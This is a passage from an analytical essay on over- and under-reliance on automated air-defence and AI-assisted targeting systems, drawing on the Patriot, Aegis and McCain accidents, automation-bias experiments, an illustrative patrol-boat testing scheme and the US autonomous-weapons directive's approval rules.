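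On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to its command centre. The officer directing the battle there gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley believes that the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The reported missile was a false track created by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor, which carries its own radar, searched for a target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

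Central Command's account differs from Hawley's. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), investigators found that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. If Hawley is right, the commanders' safeguard failed because the officer thought "ready" left the decision to fire for later, when in automatic mode the order was enough to launch.

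Under either account, people may also have wrongly treated the two batteries' matching reports as independent evidence. Central Command found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. If each battery were as good as the detector in the table, one alarm would raise the chance that a contact is hostile from 1% to 16%, and a second, independent alarm would raise it to 78%. But if both alarms had the same cause, the chance would stay at 16%. Ding reports that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, so two batteries could agree because they were interfering with each other.

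The Patriot crews had some doubts about the system. An article in the AI Incident Database cites a television reporter who was with a battery during the war and saw operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. This general doubt was not much help in the last minute, because the operators knew that some tracks were false but had no quick way to check a particular one.

### From over-reliance to under-reliance

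Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, destroying its radar but killing no one. Pilots had evidently come to see the Patriots as a threat. Ding quotes one who complained that they had been locking on to friendly aircraft regularly, and who was glad that one radar could no longer do so.

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight. Yet the Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine missiles it engaged and probably the ninth too. Within about two weeks, the coalition had gone from trusting the system without question to scarcely using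 it. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but the Air Force could not have counted on that. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Air Force's decision may still have been right. It had an urgent problem and no time to retrain crews or repair software, and friendly aircraft were still flying. The decision looks like under-reliance because it applied to every kind of target. Patriot's successes were all against ballistic missiles, and a narrower rule might have preserved some of that protection. But a narrower rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot had labelled it a ballistic missile.

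The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to the IFF system, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army gave crews more oversight and taught them to question the system's classifications. It also tried a larger command post because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer make these decisions alone.

New software followed, and Hawley's team watched soldiers train for its operational test in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers completed the training events but did not reach the required performance. During the test, Patriot crews still engaged simulated friendly aircraft too often. Hawley reported in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had barely lengthened training, and its personnel system still moved operators on before they became experts.

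### Aegis and the person in the loop

The Army modelled its larger command post on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, where a team works with the Aegis air-defence system. Aegis also gives its crew finer control than Patriot does. Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement, whereas an Aegis captain can choose from packages the crew has prepared.

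In peacetime the Navy normally sets Aegis to require a person's permission before it fires. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving officer, describes a fictional scenario in which a destroyer is sailing near a disputed reef when supersonic missiles appear with less than five seconds to impact. Aegis could respond by itself, but the crew has configured it to wait for them, and they lose the ship. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, but it illustrates how a rule against over-reliance can amount to under-reliance when the threat is fast enough.

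A person in the loop does not guarantee a good decision either. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including the rising altitude expected of an airliner, but the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them.

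Despite that evidence, Ding's account makes it doubtful that the Vincennes was the reverse of Patriot, a case in which the machine was right and its crew ignored it. The Aegis display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators in combat had to compare numbers from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar systems in combat, pressed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s but lost the argument. RCA's managers had some fair objections, including limited screen space and doubts about whether the radar could measure the rate well.

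Another possible explanation is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and later assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. If so, they relied on Aegis too much rather than too little.

The Navy's sea trials would probably not have revealed either problem. Government auditors found that crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the test threats, partly because aircraft left the area just before each event. Crews who could predict the threats would not have needed to read the altitude carefully.

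### The cruiser Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024 local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew of two ejected. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jet it destroyed for one of those missiles.

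The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a ship with several faulty sources of information. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently throughout the deployment, and the datalink that shared aircraft positions had dropped out repeatedly in the hours before the shootdown. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

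The most important finding about reliance is that the people on watch did not know the IFF system was not working. When one aircraft's equipment fails, as the Tornado's did, only that aircraft gives no reply, but when the ship's equipment fails, every friendly aircraft may appear silent, and the lack of a reply cannot help the crew tell friend from enemy. A crew unaware of the fault will count the silence as evidence of an enemy instead of discounting it. Sailors had noticed the failures during the cruise, but the information had not gone up the chain of command as it should have.

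Other findings concern people and organisation. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. Members of its crew did not follow procedures, and calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. A Navy statement quoted by Janes lists insufficient joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the practice of speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but that commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

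These findings describe a captain who had lost track of the situation and a team that could not help him regain it. Because they do not describe the crew deferring to a computer's advice to fire, the Gettysburg case is weak evidence for automation bias. It is much better evidence that people over-rely on equipment when nobody tells them it has failed.

The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and that it found the IFF problem across its ships, not just on cruisers.

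### Defences that people leave off

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the destroyer's captain had switched the computerised steering system to a backup mode. Ding writes that the captain had become used to using this mode, partly because he had not understood some of the system's automatic functions during sea trials. Two other captains had advised him to use it.

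Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and allowed crew at different stations to take control of the steering. In the confusion, nobody was sure which station controlled which propeller. This was disuse caused by opaque behaviour, because the captain avoided functions he could not predict and gave up protections he might have wanted. Sailors from other crews told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read.

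Disabling the touch screen may well have been wise, since it could move the rudder by accident. The McCain's crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, so the automatic mode might not have saved them. But the case shows that people who find a machine confusing may switch off its useful parts along with the rest.

The designers of Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s away from the ground, had to prevent under-reliance. Since the system acts by itself, a pilot who doubts it has to override it or switch it off. Because crashes are so rare, a pilot's own experience gives plenty of reasons to do so. Suppose a pilot needs saving once in 50,000 flights and the system intervenes needlessly once in 500. Over a career of 1,500 flights, the pilot can expect three needless interventions and has only a 3% chance of being saved.

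To an individual pilot, then, even an excellent system looks like a nuisance. In a fleet that makes 100,000 flights a year, the same rates produce two saves a year, so the fleet's record can justify trust that few pilots' own experience would. Recordings of saves, such as that of the unconscious student in 2016, are therefore valuable even to pilots who will never need saving. The nuisance also explains why the designers ranked avoiding interference above preventing collisions. If needless interventions lead half the pilots to switch the system off, it can save at most half of those who need it.

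By contrast, most Patriot crews had never seen the system make a mistake with a live missile, and their training did not include the fleet's test record, which would have warned them.

### Hindsight and blame

An investigator who already knows that a track was false will easily see the clues. The Army's board of inquiry into the F/A-18's loss decided that the officer in charge had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch, and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

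The Gettysburg investigation is open to the same objection. Investigators judged the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but he had only minutes to assess what they had months to assemble. They also found that he could have understood and reduced the ship's equipment and training problems beforehand. That criticism is stronger because it concerns decisions he had time to make. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the further conclusion that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot.

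Hindsight can distort the diagnosis of over-reliance too, since any crew that followed a faulty machine will afterwards seem to have trusted it too much. Warnings written before an accident offer some protection against this bias. Hawley drafted a paper on the dangers of automated air defence in 1992, and one of the Army's lead investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Similarly, the auditors who criticised the Aegis trials had finished their interviews before the Vincennes fired.

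Still, a successful prediction is less impressive if it was almost certain to come true. Hawley says that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error a system will produce but poor at predicting when or how often. Judging the value of such warnings would also require counting the ones that were not followed by an accident.

Ding's main complaint is that inquiries don't look beyond the operators. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built Aegis. After the McCain's collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's senior officers and held nobody responsible for the software. Ding argues that the decisive mistakes came years earlier, when contractors wrote detailed specifications and sailors or soldiers saw the product only after the design had become too expensive to change. Hawley also came to look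 beyond the operators. His investigation began as the "Patriot Vigilance" project, on whether they were alert enough, but he ended up blaming concepts, software, testing and training.

To support his theory, Ding contrasts these accidents with the planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had revised it repeatedly with its users, and they patched it during the airlift. The contrast is suggestive, but planning software does not have to identify a missile in under a minute. Ding's evidence would also be stronger if he could compare accident rates across many systems developed each way, rather than three accidents with one success.

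Blaming the design can also excuse a commander who knew of a fault and did nothing, or a crew that ignored a call to cease fire. A fairer test is whether another qualified crew, with the same screen, training and time, would probably have done the same. For the Tornado shootdown, the answer seems to be yes, since the crew that fired followed its rules and training. The answer is less clear for the Gettysburg. More than 30 American warships had been in sustained combat and the IFF problem was widespread, but such a shootdown was extremely rare. That points to factors particular to the Gettysburg that night, including its crew's poor integration with the carrier group, although a rare fault may have coincided with a rare situation.

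An inquiry into a strike made with AI-assisted targeting would need the same kinds of evidence: what the screen showed, how long the operator had to decide, and what other information was available. The fact that a person approved the strike would not show whether that person over-relied on the software. A record of operators approving 99 of every 100 recommendations would not show this either. If 99 in 100 were sound, operators who rejected only the bad ones would have the same approval rate as operators who rejected one in 100 at random. To tell them apart, investigators would have to know which recommendations were wrong and whether operators rejected them.

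## Testing how operators rely on the system

After an accident, investigators have to work out which of a machine's recommendations were wrong. In a test the navy already knows, because testers planted some of the wrong ones, so it can count how often watch officers catch them. (All figures for the patrol boat are again illustrative.)

The navy has to test the officers and the boat together, since neither decides alone what happens to an approaching craft. One officer may approve every mistake the boat makes, while another overrules it when it is right. Richard and colleagues therefore treat supervision as depending on the operator and the system together, and warn that having an operator present does not establish human oversight. They also point out that people can adjust their reliance on a system only if they know how well it performs, so the navy has to test the boat by itself first.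 Results from the joint trials apply only to the combination of software, display and training tested. If the navy redesigns the officer's screen, it may need new trials with officers even though the boat is unchanged.

### Two rates, and why a questionnaire cannot replace them

Two rates describe how an officer relies on the boat. The first is the share of the boat's correct calls that the officer accepts, which falls with under-reliance. The second is the share of its wrong calls that the officer rejects, which falls with over-reliance. Neither rate is enough alone, because an officer can reach 100% on the first by approving everything or on the second by refusing everything.

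The Department of Defense wants more than questionnaires about users' opinions, although it would be cheaper just to ask officers how much they trust the boat. An experiment supports the department's position. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and civilians of similar age and education answered a questionnaire about trust in AI and identified aircraft with an AI's advice. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found that a person's trust score did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. A questionnaire can still help to explain a result, for instance by showing that officers overestimate how well the boat's sensors work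 at night.

### When the team is less accurate than the machine

Suppose that in wartime the boat flags craft as hostile and asks the officer to approve action against them. Its classifier is right 90% of the time. Officers accept 95% of its right calls and reject 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 calls:

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat is right | 85.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
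| The boat is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 91.5 | 8.5 | 100 |

The team makes the right decision 89.5 times (85.5 + 4), so it is slightly less accurate than the boat alone. But the number of wrong calls that anyone acts on falls from 10 to 6.

If p is the machine's accuracy, a the share of right calls accepted and r the share of wrong calls rejected, the team's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × r.

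An officer makes the team more accurate than the boat alone only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. This requires (1 − p) × r to be greater than p × (1 − a), where p is the share of the boat's calls that are right, a is the share of those right calls the officer accepts, and r is the share of wrong calls the officer corrects. If the boat is right 90% of the time and officers reject 5% of its right calls, they have to catch more than 45% of its wrong ones. This becomes harder as the boat becomes more accurate. If it were right 99% of the time, the same officers would reject about five right calls in every 100 calls and could correct at most one wrong call, so the team would be less accurate than the boat even if they caught every mistake.

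However, accuracy counts all errors equally, and a navy should weight them by the harm they do. In the example, the officer's vetoes prevent four wrong actions per 100 calls but cause 4.5 missed intruders. If the boat is unarmed and a wrong call means a wasted trip for the launch, a missed intruder might be 20 times as bad. Counting a wasted trip as 1, the total harm per 100 calls is 10 for the boat alone and 6 + 4.5 × 20 = 96 for the team, so the officer's veto does far more harm than good.

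Now suppose the boat is armed and a wrong call means firing on a fishing crew, to which the navy assigns a penalty of 200. The total penalty is 2,000 for the boat alone and 1,290 for the team. The officers perform as they did before, but they are now worth having, although the team's six wrongful shootings in every 100 calls would still rule out fielding the boat. The navy could reasonably let the unarmed boat summon the launch by itself and require approval for anything that might kill. Commanders have to set the penalties before the test, because afterwards they could easily choose weights to suit the result.

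### A test with real crews

The Department of Defense matches the test to the human's role. With a human in the loop, testers examine whether the display conveys the machine's recommendation well enough for an informed decision. With a human on the loop, they examine whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor then responds effectively. With a human out of the loop, they have to examine the reliability of the machine alone. The department also recommends measuring whether operators perceive what is happening, understand it and can foresee what comes next. In the boat example, testers could freeze the officer's screen and ask where the nearest craft is, what it is doing and whether the boat will follow it.

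A workable trial might use 12 crews, each standing six four-hour watches over three months, with about 40 calls per watch.

The navy draws the test crews from the ordinary rota, including officers who qualified last month. The contractor's demonstrators know the boat's behavior too well to stand in for these crews.

Trials should reproduce the officer's real workload and time limits. Besides monitoring the system, the officer runs the launch, answers the radio and deals with ferry captains. If the boat takes the full minute allowed to report a 20-knot intruder, the officer has about 14 seconds to send the launch. A trial that allows two minutes would not test the same task. The department wants measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue, so some trial watches should start at midnight. It admits that its methods assume people respond predictably, and that they may not do so under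 stress.

**Planted errors.** Testers use records from the sea trials to insert wrong calls that resemble the boat's real mistakes. Operators would catch the errors too readily if they were spread evenly over easy and hard cases. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of people using an automated adviser to avoid ship collisions, the researchers made the adviser err more often on harder problems, because real automation plausibly does the same. Testers use practice craft and keep the launch from acting on planted calls against real traffic.

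Testers have to be careful how often they plant errors, because crews who meet many of them may be more alert than they would be in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people follow more wrong advice from an aid that is consistently very accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. At the boat's true rate of one wrong call in ten, the trial produces 288 wrong calls, which is enough for the test. If the boat were wrong once in 100, the same trial would produce only about 29, so the testers would have to either run it much longer or plant extra errors and treat the crews' performance as a best case.

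To test reliance under poor communications, testers delay the boat's pictures on some watches, or cut them off and let only its text reports through. An officer who can no longer see the craft may accept all of the boat's calls or reject them all. The operating conditions allow interruptions of 30 seconds, so the two rates must also be acceptable during those interruptions.

Repetition may lead officers who check carefully in the first week to hardly check at all by the twelfth. Comparing the first two watches with the last two gives 96 wrong calls in each group. If the share of wrong calls that officers reject has fallen from 60% to 40%, the trial has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop, assuming that the calls are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because one inattentive crew can account for many of the misses, so the navy should look at each crew's record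 as well as the average.

Crews should also stand some watches without the classifier, before and after they work with it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI made no fewer errors after the researchers took it away. An officer who has spent three months with a boat that ignores low grey craft may have learned to ignore them too.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

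Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then classified ten aircraft with parts of the picture hidden, with a limit of seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their own.

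Participants changed their answer in 23% of these rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence. But switching is sensible when the advice is good, so the curve measures neither of the two rates, and a higher point on it is not necessarily worse. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are more direct evidence. Their accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with their AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

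The time limits were similar to the watch officer's 14 seconds, but little else about the experiment applies to trained crews. The participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake and had not used the AI before, and half of its advice was wrong. No armed force would field an aid that unreliable, so the experiment cannot show how people behave after months of using a good one.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the answer, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice in 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill. Both groups declined correct advice in about 45% of all trials, so the cadets did not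 avoid wrong advice by refusing more good advice. Some people may have declined correct advice because they were sure of their first answer.

Military training could explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used an AI chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start. They got 77% right in practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but this may not fully account for the difference between people who can do the task and people who cannot. The participants were also cadets rather than air-defence operators, and the experiment tested only how people respond to wrong advice. It did not test whether they fail to act when the machine raises no alarm, which is the error that would let an intruder past the patrol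 boat.

People deferred far more to a robot in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

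When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). Their accuracy when it disagreed fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but they never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that it was guessing. In the second experiment they rated its ability at the task above their own, so deferring to it was not foolish. The result is better evidence that people cannot recognise a useless adviser without feedback than that they will obey any machine.

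Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection, and they used no trained crews. The contrast with the cadets is still suggestive, because people in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the contrast, but a navy could test it by giving half its officers a live camera view and the other half only the boat's label.

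Both experiments also asked people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. A watch officer usually sees the machine's label for the boat first and may never form an independent view, so the officer could well defer to the machine more often than these participants did.

Few experiments follow people who have worked with a machine for long. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. The robot's advice swayed 20 of 41 cadets and the human's swayed 10 of 21, almost the same share. Several cadets with the robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, another sign that stated trust is a poor guide to influence. The study measures neither of the two rates,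 because the dilemma had no correct answer. With groups this small, it could also easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

The largest experiments with military participants suggest the opposite. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers showed 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of an AI targeting system in real use. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the AI, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The team found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

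Of all these experiments, this one has the most relevant participants and the most realistic display. But it compares advice from an AI with advice from a human officer, and people could trust the AI less and still accept too many of its mistakes. The refusals would show under-reliance only if some of the rejected recommendations were sound. The Australian Army Research Centre, which watched people make choices in realistic simulations instead of only surveying them, likewise concluded that users may not always give weight to an AI's data. A navy therefore has no good reason to assume either that its crews will rely on the AI too much or that they will rely on it too little.

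### Displaying confidence

Unlike Patriot's icons, a display can direct the officer's attention by distinguishing strong evidence from weak. Suppose the boat marks 80 of its 100 calls as high confidence, and 78 of those are right. It marks the other 20 as low confidence, and 12 of those are right. The officer accepts every high-confidence call and studies the rest, accepting 90% of the right ones and rejecting 75% of the wrong ones. The officer then makes the right decision 94.8 times in 100 and accepts four wrong calls, compared with six before.

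This works only if the confidence figures are accurate, and an opponent will try to make them inaccurate. A disguise that completely fools the classifier produces a wrong identification with high confidence, and the officer no longer studies high-confidence identifications.

The aircraft experiments instead tested the effect of describing the adviser's record. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. It is encouraging that future officers pay attention to test results, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a difference that didn't reflect the adviser's accuracy. If a navy tells its crews that the boat is certified, they may rely on it more in conditions the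 certificate doesn't cover, so the display should also show when the boat is outside the certified conditions.

### Explanations and transparency

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between the AI and the human officers. This is an improvement if the additional strikes people approved were justified, and over-reliance if they were not.

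Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or demand too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the designs that work best make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A sentence such as "hostile because of speed and heading" may persuade a tired officer without helping them check whether it is true. A picture of the craft beside its radar track lets them see if the speed belongs to a different boat.

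An explanation can raise both accuracy and over-reliance. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and adding explanations increases the share of right calls that officers accept from 95% to 98% but cuts the share of wrong calls they reject from 40% to 25%. The team's accuracy rises from 89.5% to 90.7%, but the number of wrong calls it acts on also rises, from 6 to 7.5 in every 100 calls. A contractor could truthfully report the gain in accuracy, but for an armed boat the increase in wrong calls acted on would matter more.

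Lyons and colleagues proposed a broader kind of transparency with six facets. On the patrol boat these might become:

- Goals: the boat is guarding the north entrance, and will not leave it to chase a yacht.
- Social intent: it is approaching a dinghy to inspect it, not to ram it.
- Awareness of its surroundings: it has noticed the fog and the ferry.
- Limits at the task: it often misses craft under five metres.
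- Analysis: it ranked this craft first because of its speed.
- Teamwork: it expects the officer to cover the south.

They proposed this without claiming to have found that it improves decisions. Stating the boat's limits gives the officer a reason to doubt particular calls, whereas stating its goals mostly helps the officer predict where it will go. The officer also wouldn't have time to read six panels on one screen. A navy could add one facet at a time and keep those that improve either rate without making the other unacceptably worse.

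### Training and forced delay

If people who know a little about AI are the most inclined to follow it, as the survey results suggest, a brief familiarisation course could increase over-reliance before longer training reduces it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not train anyone, so those with more knowledge may have differed in other ways.

People who have only seen a machine succeed have little reason to check it, so Lyell and Coiera's finding about constantly accurate aids is a better reason to show crews failures. The failures need to be specific, because a general suspicion like the Patriot crews' does not help an officer judge a particular call. An officer who has watched the boat mistake a buoy for a dinghy six times, always with the sun low behind the buoy, knows when to check the boat's calls. To test this training, the navy can give it to a randomly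 chosen half of its crews and, three months later, compare how often the two groups accept right and wrong calls. If the trained crews accepted fewer right calls, that would mean the training had mainly taught suspicion.

Another approach is to slow people down. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which design features that forced people to think reduced their excessive trust in an AI. Such features include giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears and showing it only on request. The task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from a watch officer's 14-second decision. A compulsory 20-second pause would let the intruder reach the entrance before the launch. Delay is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to board a craft that has been at anchor all day.

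Requiring operators to make their own judgement first is not enough, because Holbrook's participants did this and still reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed. More time to think also helps little if operators have nothing to check the machine's answer against.

### When approval becomes a formality

An officer's approval adds nothing to accuracy when they reject wrong calls no more often than right ones. Someone who approves 95% of calls without looking will accept 95% of the right ones and reject 5% of the wrong ones, so the two rates add up to 100%. The officers in the earlier example accept 95% of the right calls and reject 40% of the wrong ones, a total of 135%, so their judgement helps distinguish right calls from wrong ones.

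Recommendations can arrive so fast that even a conscientious officer's review becomes a formality. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could produce 50 in a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one officer can make 48 in an eight-hour shift. At 200 recommendations a day, an officer who checks 48 at random and approves the rest unread can expect to catch at most 24% of the mistakes, however skilled they are. Staff cuts have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that judgement risks becoming procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people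 can question them.

Orders can also keep reviewers from making the real decision, even when there is plenty of time. According to early reports, Israeli reviewers had only seconds to consider each suspected combatant identified by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If reviewers must approve every call above a set score, whoever set the score made the real decision. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias because the fault lies with the organisation's procedures, and retraining the reviewers would not correct it.

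Shereshevsky considers it an assumption, repeated by scholars without enough evidence, that operators "rubber-stamp" AI recommendations. His team's experiments partly support him, since participants approved fewer strikes when the advice came from an AI, which means they were not simply approving every recommendation. But the participants knew that researchers were studying their choices, so the experiments cannot show how operators respond after reviewing some two hundred recommendations in a shift.

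The navy can measure this for its own boat by planting errors late in long, busy watches. If officers on those watches reject wrong calls no more often than right ones, the certifier should judge the boat as though no human were in the loop, using the boat's 10% error rate instead of the team's 6%. An armed boat that would be unacceptable without an officer then remains unacceptable with one until the navy reduces the number of calls, adds officers or gives them a way to check the information the boat gives them.

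## Granting, limiting and renewing approval

After the sea trials, the red team's attacks and the watches with real officers, someone has to read the results and make a decision. That person has to settle which tasks the patrol boat may do, who answers for what the tests left uncertain, and when the permission runs out. (All figures for the boat are again illustrative.)

### Who signs for an autonomous weapon

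The United States first issued rules for autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons and of semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also show that it will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off the attack or consult an operator if it cannot.

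The directive defines failure broadly, counting jamming, false signals, decoys and human error as causes, so a contractor cannot dismiss a wrong shot as the result of enemy deception. It requires an acceptable level of risk that still lets the weapon do its job, rather than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. It does not set a numerical limit.

Senior officials therefore have to judge what is acceptable. Unless an exemption applies, three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding.

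| Subject | What they verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it at an appropriate level | Demonstrations with the real displays, training and tactics have shown that they can |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Testers have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
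| Failures | The design keeps their probability and consequences low | The protections are in place, and someone is watching for changes in environment, data and use |
| Correction | No separate check | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The first review comes early enough to change the design. This matters because Ding traced several accidents to contractors who had finalized their designs before sailors or soldiers saw them.

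The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation oversees realistic testing independently of the people who buy weapons. The director sets test standards, judges whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met them, and has a representative in the working group that supports the review. However, the director is not among the signatories and has no veto under the directive.

Outsiders can say little about how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in March 2019, more than six years after the review began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

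### Exemptions, waivers and the human in the loop

The directive covers the patrol boat only if the navy arms it, and even then the boat may not need the senior review. If the navy were American, the rules would apply roughly as follows:

| Version of the boat | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| Unarmed sentry | Outside the directive |
| Armed, and fires only at targets the officer has selected | Testing and legal review, but no senior review |
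| Armed, and picks its own targets among uncrewed attack boats rushing at crewed ships, while an officer can stop it | Testing and legal review, but probably no senior review |
| Armed, picks its own targets, and may still fire after losing its radio link | Testing, legal review and both senior reviews |
| Carries only a jammer that disables uncrewed craft | Testing and legal review, but no senior review, even if nobody supervises it |

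The third version relies on an exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only to "materiel" targets, so lawyers would have to decide how to treat an attacking dinghy with people in it. Both also require an operator who can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, which nobody ashore can do once the link is lost.

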